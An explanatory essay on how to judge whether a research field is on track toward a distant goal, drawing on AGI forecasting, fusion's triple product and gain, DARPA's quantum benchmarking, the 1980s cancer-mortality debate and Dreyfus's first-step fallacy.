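# Judging whether a scientific field is on track toward a distant goal, and what history shows about how long breakthroughs take

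## What it means for a field to be on track

Artificial intelligence (AI) became an organised field of research in the summer of 1956, when a small group of scientists met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, according to the college's *The Research Conference Where AI Began*. One of the field's central aims ever since has been artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a forecasting report for the grant-maker then named Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Seventy years after the Dartmouth meeting, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for testing AI systems against the range of human mental abilities, still treats AGI as a future milestone. Some people in the industry said in 2026 that AGI had already arrived, but they did not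 agree on how to define it.

If the goal does still lie ahead, is seventy years without reaching it a failure? People who fund, join or regulate any field whose goal may be decades or centuries off have to answer the same question before they know the outcome. Counting the years does not help them much, partly because "failing" can mean several things.

### Three meanings of failure

A critic who says a field is off track may mean that its goal is unreachable. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy et al., 1955) states the conjecture on which AI research rests, that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. If the conjecture is false, more time and money will not help. But to show that it is false, a critic needs an argument about what machines cannot do, not just the observation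 that the research has taken a long time.

A critic may instead mean only that researchers will not reach the goal by a certain date. This is a much weaker claim, and Davidson's numbers show how far apart the two can lie. His central estimate starts with a 10 percent weight on AGI being impossible. It nevertheless gives AGI only an 8 percent chance of arriving by 2036 and a 20 percent chance by 2100. On those figures "not this century" is a good bet and "never" is a poor one. (The estimate uses only the effort spent and the absence of AGI up to the end of 2020. It deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems were, so it illustrates the distinction and is no guide to the odds in late 2026.)

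Critics may also object that the effort would do more good elsewhere. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes this complaint. Someone can hold this view and still think AGI is possible, or even near, because the view depends on what else the same people and money could achieve. A project with a small chance of success can also deserve its budget if the potential benefit is large enough.

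John McCarthy, who organised the Dartmouth meeting, unexpectedly met this version of the charge while debating James Lighthill, a British specialist in fluid dynamics who had written a critical report on AI. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, McCarthy (1990) recalls pointing out that scientists had studied turbulence for 100 years without fully understanding it. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy was astonished, and later regretted that the BBC had cut the exchange, because it would have helped viewers judge Lighthill's standard for abandoning a science. Other specialists in fluid dynamics did not give up, and by McCarthy's account they went on to make considerable advances. Lighthill's reply required only that a century of partial results be too little progress, not that turbulence be beyond human understanding, and applying that standard would close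 down many fields.

### A goal, a date and a level of effort

Saying that a field is on track means that it will probably reach a stated goal by a stated date, given a stated level of effort. People can check the claim only if it includes all three.

The Dartmouth proposal had all three, for a modest goal. It predicted that ten people working for two months would make a significant advance on at least one of a handful of problems, including getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. It gave no date for its far larger aim of simulating every feature of intelligence, so it set no deadline for AGI that the field could have missed. In 1990, McCarthy thought human-level performance in all domains might take between 5 and 500 years, because researchers had yet to identify some of the basic conceptual problems. That range runs from 1995 to 2490, so a field without AGI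 in 2026 is neither early nor late by his estimate. Forecasters who want to be more precise state a *timeline*, by which they mean a probability distribution over the date of success. It gives, for example, the probability of success by 2036 and by 2100.

The level of effort matters because a field can do much more research in some years than in others. Davidson ran his calculation three ways. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4 percent when he counted calendar years, 8 percent when he counted growth in the total stock of research done (in researcher-years), and 15 percent when he counted growth in the computing power behind the largest AI systems, though for that last figure he also gave half the weight to a later starting date for the field. The estimates rise because he expected the number of researchers and the amount of computing power to grow quickly, so that each coming year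 would include more attempts. He assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11 percent a year until 2036. At that steady rate, a field does as much work in its latest seven years as in all the years before them.

However, more effort does not always achieve a goal sooner. McCarthy gave the example of ICOT, the Japanese institute that ran a national computing programme in the 1980s. Some of its goals for 1992 needed conceptual advances that, he wrote, could not be scheduled no matter how much money was spent. Forecasters who assume a doubled budget therefore need to state whether a lack of money is what limits the field.

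The hardest part of judging whether a field is on track is defining the goal. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote in an essay that AGI was already here. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that they based this claim on the ability of large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text) to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. On this reading, the "general" in AGI means broad, so a system can be general even if it does many things badly.

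*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a more demanding standard, defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper measures this with a score from 0 to 100 percent, based on the kinds of tests psychologists give people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 earned full marks in two of the ten areas and none in another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how to judge claims about AGI, points out that this standard requires an AI to match the adult in every area, so brilliance in some areas cannot make up for a gap such as weak long-term memory.

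So by the first definition AI research reached its goal after 67 years, and by the second it was still 43 points short two years later. Both definitions are in print and both have serious defenders. (Those scores belong to models that newer ones have since replaced. They show what the definition does to the verdict, and are no measure of AI in late 2026.)

Even on a single scale, whether AI is on track for AGI can depend on the level chosen. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, which has levels for performance at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults across most tasks, and a top level for performance above all humans. A forecast of "AGI by 2040" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a level. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick's essay on a new model from the AI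 company Anthropic, uses another standard, which is being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. Mollick judges that AI has "almost" met this standard, which is easier because it excludes physical work and dealings with other people.

Public arguments about whether a field has reached its goal often leave the goal undefined. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

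Proving the Riemann hypothesis is about as clear as a scientific goal can be, but even here the finishing date depends on whose standard is used. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's AI model Claude, released a proof written in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after checks that included comparing the theorem he had proved with a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. According to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians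 before it considers awarding its million-dollar prize. The proof that the checkers certified in November 2026 therefore cannot meet the institute's standard before late 2028.

What the proof implied about AI again depended on definitions. Elon Musk took it as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the AI researcher Yann LeCun's reply that AI still could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours. Their facts do not conflict, because Musk was judging AI by the best thing it could do and LeCun by something it could not do.

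### Outside and inside views

Once the goal is fixed, there are two broad ways to forecast it. An *inside view* works from the details of the case, such as its methods, obstacles, and recent trends. McCarthy took this view when he argued that machines would need common sense, that common sense would need better formal logic, and that nobody knew what the improvements to logic would be. An *outside view* sets those details aside and relies on how long similar efforts have taken. McCarthy used this view too, in the same memo, when he observed that logic had taken 150 years to get from Leibniz to Boole and another 40 from Boole to Frege.

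The set of similar efforts is called the *reference class*, and choosing it takes judgement. Davidson considers placing AGI among ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and also considers placing it among developments that transform work and society. These classes may give different odds.

McCarthy's two gaps also illustrate *survivorship bias*, the error of studying only the efforts that succeeded. He could measure each gap only because it ended in a discovery. His sample leaves out the improvements to logic that people had sought but not yet found, so it makes progress look faster than it was.

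An effort that is still going is a *censored case*, meaning that its full duration is unknown except that it exceeds the time spent so far. Until the Riemann hypothesis was resolved in November 2026, an accurate list of famous mathematical problems would have recorded its duration as "more than 167 years". The duration is now known to be 167 years. An analyst who drops the open cases from such a list, or records their elapsed time as final, will make breakthroughs look quicker than they are. On the stricter definitions of AGI, the effort to build it is also a censored case, at 70 years so far.

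The last term is the *annual chance of success*, the probability that a field will reach its goal in the next year, given that nobody has reached it yet. Statisticians call this the hazard rate. A field with a steady annual chance of 1 percent has a 50 percent chance of succeeding within 69 years.

### How much seventy barren years count

We can work out how strongly a long wait counts against a field by comparing two hypotheses about how hard its goal is, assuming for simplicity that the chance of success is the same every year. Under the slow hypothesis, the median duration is 100 years, meaning that half of all such efforts would succeed within a century. Under the fast one, the median is 30 years.

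If the annual chance of success is constant, the probability of no success halves with each median duration that passes. With a median of *m* years, it is 2^(−t/m) after *t* years. The probability of 70 years without success is therefore 2^(−70/100), or about 62 percent, under the slow hypothesis and 2^(−70/30), or about 20 percent, under the fast one. The table adds two more pessimistic hypotheses.

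| Median duration | Annual chance of success | Probability of no success in 70 years | Chance of success in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 2.3% | 20% | 21% |
| 100 years | 0.7% | 62% | 7% |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% | 95% | 0.7% |
| Never | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The evidence favours the 100-year hypothesis over the 30-year one by 62 to 20, or about 3 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, one's earlier odds are multiplied by that ratio. Someone who thought the two equally likely in 1956 should now put about 76 percent on the slow one, and someone who began at 3 to 1 in favour of the fast one should now be close to undecided. The effect on forecasts is smaller still. Someone who began with even odds would have given the field a 14 percent chance of success in its first decade and, after seventy years without success, should give it a 10 percent chance in the next.

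Seventy years of waiting are even weaker evidence that the goal is unreachable. They favor "never" over the 100-year hypothesis by only 1.6 to 1, and over the 1,000-year hypothesis by about 1.05 to 1, which is almost no evidence. A critic who believes that AGI is impossible needs some other reason.

Davidson reaches a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model, in which the annual chance of success is unknown and the forecaster assigns probabilities to many possible values. He finds that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it won't be built by 2036. In his model, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5 percent must have expected, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

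The model's obvious weakness is its assumption that the chance of success is the same every year, which Davidson calls unrealistic. If researchers must make several discoveries in sequence, the annual chance of reaching the goal is tiny in the early decades, then rises to a peak and slowly declines. Failure in the early years is then weaker grounds for pessimism, since even an optimist would have expected it. Davidson compared a sequential model with his simpler one and found that, after a few decades, their estimates of the chance that the next attempt would succeed were within a factor of two of each other. However, he tried only a few sequential models and does not consider the question settled.

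A more serious limitation is that the calculation uses only one fact about the field, that its goal is still unmet. It gives the same 62 percent to a field that has solved nine tenths of its problems in 70 years and to one that has solved none. Davidson lists this among the weaknesses of his method, and grants that for some people the most important evidence is how near the goal is and how fast researchers are approaching it.

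## Choosing a measure of progress

Anyone judging how near a goal is has to decide what to measure. Most fields have several possible measures, and these often lead to different conclusions.

A good measure has three properties. Researchers can take it the same way each time, so that this year's reading is comparable with one from 1980. It has a known value at which the field has reached its goal. And nobody can improve it without bringing the goal closer. The number of papers published each year is easy to count, but no number of papers amounts to success, and a field can publish more every year without getting closer to its goal. Test scores for AI systems do have a maximum, but a developer can raise a score by training the system on the test questions.

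Nuclear fusion comes about as close as any long-running field to having a measure with all three properties.

### Fusion

Fusion power would come from joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so they fuse in useful numbers only in a plasma (a gas of charged particles) at around 100 million degrees. A plasma that hot loses heat quickly. To produce useful energy, fusion must release more energy than the machine uses to heat the plasma.

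In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions for this. Each fusion needs two nuclei to meet, so the fusion power in a cubic metre of plasma grows with the square of the density, *n*. That cubic metre loses heat at a rate proportional to *nT*/*τ*, where *T* is the temperature and *τ* is the energy confinement time, meaning the heat stored in the plasma divided by the rate at which it leaks out. Dividing the fusion power by the rate of heat loss gives *nτ* times a factor that depends only on temperature. A thin plasma that holds its heat for seconds can therefore do as well as a dense one that holds it for a fraction of a second, provided both are hot enough.

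At the temperatures reactor designers aim for, that last factor grows roughly in proportion to *T*. The ratio of fusion power to heat loss is then roughly proportional to *n* × *T* × *τ*, which physicists call the *triple product*. They measure the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV corresponds to about 11.6 million degrees.

*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) compiles the published results of dozens of machines. In 1969 T-3, a Soviet tokamak (a ring-shaped chamber that holds plasma in a magnetic field), reached a triple product of 2 × 10¹⁶ keV·s/m³. Alcator A in Massachusetts reached 2.4 × 10¹⁹ in 1978, the Joint European Torus (JET) in England reached 6.1 × 10²⁰ in 1991, and the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton reached 7.9 × 10²⁰ in 1995. The triple product therefore rose 40,000-fold in 26 years, doubling about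 every 20 months. Breakeven, the point at which fusion releases as much energy as the heating supplies, requires about 10²¹ at a temperature near 20 keV.

By this measure TFTR was four fifths of the way to breakeven. In fact it released only 16 percent as much power as its heating systems put in. This ratio of fusion energy out to heating energy in is the *scientific gain*, and it has sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the triple product:

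| Experiment | Temperature (keV) | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Scientific gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFTR, February 1995 | 43 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.16 |
| JET, October 1997 | 28 | about 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.63 |
| National Ignition Facility, August 2017 | 4.5 | 1.7 × 10²² | 0.03 |
| National Ignition Facility, August 2021 | 10.9 | 1.6 × 10²² | 0.69 |

TFTR owed its record to an exceptionally high temperature, but above about 30 keV, extra heat raises the triple product without a matching rise in gain. MagLIF, an American machine that compresses magnetised fuel, passed 10²¹ in 2018, but at only 2.6 keV it was too cold to come near breakeven. Wurzel and Hsu therefore warn readers to check the temperature behind any claim about the triple product.

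The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California had a different problem, because its triple product can fall just as the experiment succeeds. NIF fires 192 laser beams at a target containing a tiny fuel capsule, and the resulting X-rays crush the capsule. Once the fuel begins to heat itself, it blows apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time. The 2021 shot in the table had a slightly lower triple product than the 2017 shot but released about 25 times as much energy. Wurzel and Hsu stop tracking NIF's triple product after the 2021 shot and track NIF's scientific gain instead.

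That gain was 0.01 in 2013 and still only 0.09 in February 2021, then rose to 0.69 six months later. On 5 December 2022 it passed 1 for the first time in any controlled fusion experiment, when 2.05 megajoules (MJ) of laser energy produced 3.15 MJ of fusion energy. On 7 April 2025, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF, 2.08 MJ produced 8.6 MJ, a gain of 4.13. That was still the record in late November 2026, according to an article on the technology site iXBT about a redesigned fuel capsule, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026). We can infer little about the physics from this pause, because damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit on the laser's energy, as Brunton (2026) reported in *National Ignition Facility Update*.

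Scientific gain has a clear endpoint, but that endpoint is breakeven, not a power station. TRT World's *US scientists announce fusion milestone raising hopes for clean power* reported that the lasers drew about 300 MJ from the electrical grid for the December 2022 shot, so the fusion energy was about 1 percent of the electricity used. If the 2025 record shot drew a similar amount, it returned about 3 percent, and some of that would be lost in turning heat into electricity. NIF's builders did not design it as an efficient power plant, so better lasers could close part of the gap. Kimberly Budil, the laboratory's director, said in 2022 that a few decades of concerted research could put scientists in a position to build a power plant.

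Gain also leaves out sustained operation. JET's gain fell from 0.63 in its best shot of 1997 to 0.37 in a shot in 2023, but the energy released rose from 14 MJ to 69 MJ. The later campaign aimed for the long pulses that a power station needs rather than a record gain.

Neither measure covers cost or materials. Fusing deuterium and tritium releases most of the energy as fast neutrons, which make the surrounding structure radioactive. A commercial reactor must withstand these neutrons for years, at a price electricity companies will pay. In *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2021) call Lawson's criterion only one of many equally important factors that determine whether a fusion design becomes commercially viable.

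### What the 1976 fusion plan promised

No tokamak in the 2025 compilation beat TFTR's triple product in the three decades after 1995. A graph of these results doesn't show how hard researchers were trying to raise the triple product, so it can make the field look stalled whether or not they were trying hard. The history of American fusion funding is a reason to ask about their level of effort.

The US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) ran the country's fusion programme in the mid-1970s. In ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), the planners declined to give a single date for a demonstration reactor. They wrote five schedules, which they called Logics, and attached a different date to each:

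| Schedule | Level of effort | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary level of funding | Perhaps never |
| Logic II | Moderate growth, with new projects waiting for money | Early 21st century |
| Logic III | Aggressive growth, with ample but limited funding | Late 1990s |
| Logic IV | Many problems tackled at once, with money a secondary limit | Early to mid-1990s |
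| Logic V | All reasonable requests granted immediately | Around 1990 |

The planners worked out Logic III in most detail. Under that plan, a reactor would be running in 1998. They estimated that reaching a demonstration reactor would cost roughly $15 billion in total, in 1978 dollars. They wrote that optimistic or pessimistic assumptions would shift the dates substantially, and that a programme could aim for an earlier date on the same budget if it accepted more risk.

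The money for the faster schedules did not come. According to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, fusion research took major cuts in the 1980s and 1990s, and the United States built no new major machine on the path to a reactor after TFTR. The reference plan had called for three more: a machine to test ignition, an experimental power reactor, and the demonstration reactor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, Congress gave the programme 40 percent less for fiscal year 1996 than the Department of Energy had requested.

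American fusion researchers gave 1998 as the date for a reactor on a condition that nobody met, so it is unfair to say that they promised one by then and failed to deliver it. In the same document's description of Logic I, they also warned of what might happen under steady but arbitrary funding.

This does not prove that the money would have produced a reactor. The planners were asking for a budget, and their schedule for Logic III assumed adequate progress in physics and engineering. The United States never tried the plan, so the dates projected in 1976 remain untested. Better evidence should come from two large tokamaks, the private American SPARC and the international ITER in France. In 2025 Wurzel and Hsu listed the machines' projected dates as 2027 and 2039, respectively. ITER's designers expect a triple product of up to 7.4 × 10²¹, more than nine times TFTR's. If the new machines fall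 well short of expectations, that would suggest the long plateau owes more to physics, and less to a shortage of machines, than it now appears.

### Quantum computing

Quantum computing has no equivalent of the triple product. A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1 that ordinary bits cannot. Heat, stray fields and imperfect controls disturb the qubits. If each operation goes wrong once in 1,000 tries, a calculation of 1,000 operations has a 37 percent chance of finishing without an error, and a calculation of 10,000 operations has almost no chance. Many of the calculations people want to run need millions or billions of operations.

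Engineers hope to solve this with *logical qubits*. They spread the information of one logical qubit over many physical ones, check the group repeatedly for errors, and correct what they find. This works only if the physical qubits' error rate is below a certain threshold. Above it, adding more qubits introduces errors faster than the checks can remove them.

A simple count of qubits is a misleading measure of progress because the number needed depends heavily on their error rate. For the surface code, a widely studied error-correction scheme, a common approximation for the error rate of a logical qubit is 0.1 × (*p*/*p*ₜ)^((*d*+1)/2), where *p* is the error rate of the physical qubits, *p*ₜ is the threshold of about 1 percent, and *d* is an odd number describing the size of the code. Each logical qubit uses 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits. If a calculation can tolerate one logical error in a trillion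 steps, each logical qubit needs 10,657 physical qubits at a physical error rate of 0.5 percent, but only 881 at 0.1 percent. Cutting the physical error rate by a factor of five therefore increases the number of logical qubits a company can build as much as making the machine about twelve times larger.

Counting logical qubits is better, but the count means little without their error rate. Even with both numbers, comparing machines is hard, because companies build qubits out of trapped ions, superconducting circuits, single atoms, silicon and light, and these differ in speed and in how the qubits connect. In TechTarget's *DARPA quantum computing benchmark test seeks 'utility scale'*, Joe Altepeter, who then managed the main US government programme for assessing quantum computers, compared the field to the Wild West. He said that makers of ordinary chips have fairly obvious things to measure.

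His programme, the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, belongs to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for ambitious research. It starts from the goal and works backwards. DARPA asks whether anyone can build a machine by 2033 whose computational value exceeds its cost, and assesses each company's design on its own merits:

- In Stage A, a company describes a machine that could plausibly meet the goal, and can receive up to $1 million.
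- In Stage B, it submits a research plan, the risks in that plan, and the prototypes that would reduce them, for up to $15 million.
- In Stage C, government evaluators work with the company to check that the machine can be built and will run as intended, for up to $300 million.

By 8 October 2026 the agency had evaluated more than 20 organisations. Six were in Stage C: Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft and PsiQuantum. DARPA judged it more likely than not that at least one company would succeed by 2033.

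Its reasoning is that different designs face different obstacles, so one company's failure does not mean the others will fail. A rough calculation shows how much this assumption matters. If the six companies' chances were independent, each would need only an 11 percent chance of success for the odds of at least one success to reach 50 percent. If there were also a 30 percent chance of a common problem that would stop all six, each would need a 19 percent chance in the cases where that problem did not arise.

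Finding useful algorithms is a plausible candidate for such a problem, because every design depends on them. A quantum computer has computational value only if people have valuable calculations to run on it. Jacobs, in *Quantum computing made measurable progress toward real-world use in 2025*, reports that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about the field's claims, thought the main hardware components were more or less in place by late 2025, but still saw enormous engineering questions ahead and a need for new algorithms. Ryan Babbush of Google's quantum team said that hardware was ahead of useful software.

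The DARPA exercise is hard for companies to game, at least in Stage C, because outside experts test the hardware. But its target can move, because faster ordinary computers would reduce the value of a quantum one. The agency has also used more than one target. A presentation by DARPA (2025) distinguishes scientific utility, worth more than $10 million, from industrial utility, worth more than $1 billion, and treats breaking a standard form of encryption as a separate milestone.

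Outsiders also have trouble tracking how the result changes over time. In December 2025 Altepeter called success by 2033 more likely than not, and said he had not expected to reach that conclusion so soon. In March 2026 his successor, Micah Stoutimore, said it "now seems likely" (Collins, 2026, *DARPA Launches New QBI Solicitation to Evaluate Utility-Scale Quantum Computing Concepts*). By October the agency "increasingly" expected it, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. The agency's confidence seems to have grown, but without percentages nobody can tell by how much. The companies' own milestones may provide an earlier check. IBM, for example, expects to deliver its first fault-tolerant system (one that keeps errors under control throughout a calculation) in 2029.

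### The war on cancer

Cancer researchers disagreed about whether they were making progress, even though they had decades of excellent data. The National Cancer Act of 1971 had greatly expanded American cancer research, but Bailar and Smith (1986) concluded in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the country was losing its war against cancer.

Bailar and Smith found that between 1950 and 1982 more Americans developed cancer and more died of it, even after adjusting for the ageing of the population, yet patients' survival rates improved. They chose age-adjusted mortality from all cancers combined as the best single measure of progress. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Accuracy of Critical Report Questioned*, that rate rose from 170.2 deaths per 100,000 people in 1962 to 185.1 in 1982, an increase of about 9 percent.

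Survival rates can rise without anyone living longer, because survival time is measured from diagnosis. Suppose a man's cancer will kill him at 70. If doctors find it when he is 67, he survives for three years. If a new scan finds it at 63, he survives for seven and counts as a success in the five-year survival figures, although he still dies at 70. Screening can also raise survival rates by finding tumours that would never have harmed anyone. If 1,000 people have a dangerous cancer and 400 survive it, the survival rate is 40 percent. If doctors also diagnose 500 harmless cases, the rate rises to 60 percent, while the number of deaths stays at 600.

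Earlier diagnosis alone can't lower the mortality rate in this way, because the rate counts deaths in the whole population. Cancer mostly kills older people, so an ageing country will have more cancer deaths even if the risk at every age stays the same. The age adjustment corrects for this by averaging the death rates of the different age groups using a fixed mix of ages.

Leaders of the National Cancer Institute, the government body in charge of the research, defended their programme (The Cancer Letter, *NCI Leaders, Others Defend Cancer Program Against Bailar's Charge*, 1986). Peter Greenwald, a senior official there, objected that a single statistic could not sum up research, prevention, screening and treatment. *Cancer Undefeated* (1997), a follow-up by Bailar and Heather Gornik, lists critics' main objections.

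One objection was that combining all cancers hides successes. If doctors halve the deaths from a cancer that causes 2 percent of all cancer deaths, the total falls by only 1 percent. Bailar and Smith had acknowledged progress against several uncommon cancers. The total was still the right figure for their question, which was how much the whole effort had reduced cancer deaths. Using the total also kept anyone from selecting only the cancers that showed progress.

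Critics also said, correctly, that age adjustment misleads when the trends differ between age groups. Suppose the death rate falls from 80 to 70 per 100,000 among people under 65 and rises from 1,000 to 1,050 among people over 65. If older people make up 10 percent of the standard population, the adjusted rate falls from 172 to 168. If they make up 20 percent, it rises from 264 to 266. The choice of standard population therefore determines whether the measure shows progress. The remedy is to publish the rates for each age group alongside the adjusted rate.

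The critics' most important objection was that doctors had not yet put completed research into practice and that more findings were on the way. Mortality does lag behind research. A death in 1982 might reflect a treatment chosen in the late 1970s and cigarettes smoked in the 1950s. But a prediction of later results needs to include a date by which they are expected, as does any other claim that a field is on track.

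In 1997 Bailar and Gornik examined 12 more years of data. They found that age-adjusted cancer death rates were "barely declining", according to the University of Chicago Chronicle (1997), and saw little reason to change the earlier verdict of qualified failure. In 2017 Science-Based Medicine, a website on which doctors assess medical claims, described slow but steady falls in the death rates for most cancers. The American cancer death rate peaked in 1991 and was about a third lower by the early 2020s.

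Bailar and Smith had therefore read their measure correctly, five years before it began to fall. They had described the results up to 1982, and a lagging measure could not show what would follow. The later fall does not vindicate everything their critics were defending, because fewer people die of lung cancer when fewer smoke, whether or not treatment has improved. Such a fall is progress toward fewer deaths but not toward a cure. Bailar wanted more of the research effort to go into prevention, so a fall due to less smoking would support his advice as much as his critics' optimism.

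There is also no agreed death rate at which the war would count as won, so mortality figures can show whether things are improving but not how far there is left to go.

### A checklist for choosing a measure

- Write down what would still be missing on the day the measure reached its target. For NIF's scientific gain, the answer included nearly all the electricity that powered the lasers.
- Look for two past results that the measure puts in the wrong order, as the triple product does with TFTR and JET.
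- Record the money spent and the machines built next to the measure. Otherwise a lack of attempts can look like a lack of progress.
- Find out how many years pass before new work affects the figure, and ask anyone who promises later results to name a date.
- Break an average into its parts and see whether different weights would reverse the trend.
- Where the measure is expert judgement, ask for a probability, and ask which obstacles could stop every approach at once.

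## Whether progress so far leads to the goal

A field's measure of progress can improve for years even though its methods will never reach the goal. Early machine translation is an example. In 1954 Anthony Oettinger produced the first mechanical dictionary, a program that replaced the words of one language with those of another, and many people expected good automatic translation to follow soon. Over the next ten years, five US government agencies spent about $16 million on the research. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who reported that figure in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), called the result the most unequivocal failure in AI.

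Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, explained in 1960 that researchers had solved many problems quickly and wrongly concluded that they had nearly finished. They had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. For example, a program that translates "The book is in the pen" has to determine whether the pen is a writing tool or an enclosure. A bigger dictionary would not help, but the program could do it if it had data on the usual sizes of books and pens. Even then, it could be wrong about a James Bond film, where the book might really be inside a fountain pen, as Dreyfus pointed out in a 1974 exchange in The New York Review of Books.

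### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus later credited Bar-Hillel with identifying the *first-step fallacy*, the mistake of treating a successful first step as proof that the last step is possible. In 1965 Dreyfus compared AI researchers to a man who is hypnotised by the moon and inches up the last branches of a tree to reach it. In a later version, a monkey climbs a tree and claims to be making progress toward the moon, and although it is getting closer, it will never get there by climbing. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly argued in 2021 that success at narrow tasks is not necessarily a step toward general intelligence.

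Dreyfus was attacking an argument that Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had made in the introduction to a 1963 anthology on AI. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Programs can already do some things that require intelligence.
2. Human intelligence lies further along the same continuum.
3. Nobody has shown that there is an insurmountable hurdle on the way.
4. So there is no reason to suppose that researchers will never get there.

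Dreyfus replied with a parody in which a fifteenth-century alchemist uses almost the same words about the "continuum of substances" and the philosopher's stone. Alchemists had early successes too, such as distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and nobody had proved that they could not make gold.

The parody shows that the second premise needs its own support. Without that support, early success does not guarantee that the field will reach its goal. But Dreyfus eventually went further and wrote that there was no reason to think AI was making progress at all. That does not follow, because early success can be evidence of progress even if it falls far short of proof.

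Suppose we give a method a 30 percent chance of leading to the goal. If it leads there, it has a 90 percent chance of solving the easy problems. If it is a dead end, it still has a 60 percent chance, since dead ends often start well. If the method solves the easy problems, we should raise our estimate from 30 to 39 percent. If it fails, we should cut the estimate to 10 percent. Suppose instead that the method solves a harder problem, one that 80 percent of methods that lead to the goal would solve, but only 10 percent of dead ends. Starting again from 30 percent, our estimate should rise to 77 percent.

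So a success is weaker evidence of progress the more often a dead end would also have produced it. The monkey's climb is no evidence at all, because we already know how tall trees are. In a real field, nobody knows how far an approach can go, so critics who use the comparison are assuming that the current approach will fall short, which is what they need to show.

Dreyfus tried to show that progress on easier problems would not extend to harder ones. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas. In his view, computers could handle rote association, such as looking up words, and simple formal problems, such as checkers. He expected them to make only limited progress on complex formal problems, such as chess, and none on informal activities, such as understanding ordinary language, where people rely on context that nobody has spelled out. He thought major advances in the two harder areas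 would require "computers of an entirely different sort".

This prediction has fared badly. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and ordinary digital computers now translate everyday prose well. However, researchers built modern translation programs by having them learn from vast numbers of examples, not by enlarging the mechanical dictionary. On language, then, Dreyfus was right to doubt the method but wrong to think that digital computers were the obstacle. His own example of alchemy also shows that a goal may be reachable even when a critic is right that one method will never achieve it. As he noted, people did eventually make gold from lead, but by working on the atomic nucleus.

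### Replies to Dreyfus

When Dreyfus and his brother Stuart renewed the attack two decades later, McCarthy (1986) agreed in *Reply to Dreyfus's* that nobody had solved the problem of giving machines common sense, but said this did not prove that nobody could. Researchers had formulated the problem in the 1950s, and one of the main ideas for dealing with it had appeared only in the late 1970s. This was formalised *non-monotonic reasoning*, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, if we are told that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety can fly, but we withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. McCarthy added that he had expected AI to be difficult ever since he proposed his own approach in 1958, so his confidence did not depend on easy early successes.

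McCarthy's reply works against a claim that the goal is impossible, but it gives little reason to think that formal logic was the right route, since an alchemist could also have said that science takes a long time. McCarthy did make a more specific criticism of the Dreyfus brothers' view that people learn skills from experience instead of following rules. In effect, he argued that this view was a promising first step but that they had no second step. He wrote that they seemed to treat each skill as learned separately, which did not explain how people combine information from different sources. For example, Sherlock Holmes inferred that a horse trainer had stolen a horse by combining the facts that a dog had not barked and that the trainer was its master.

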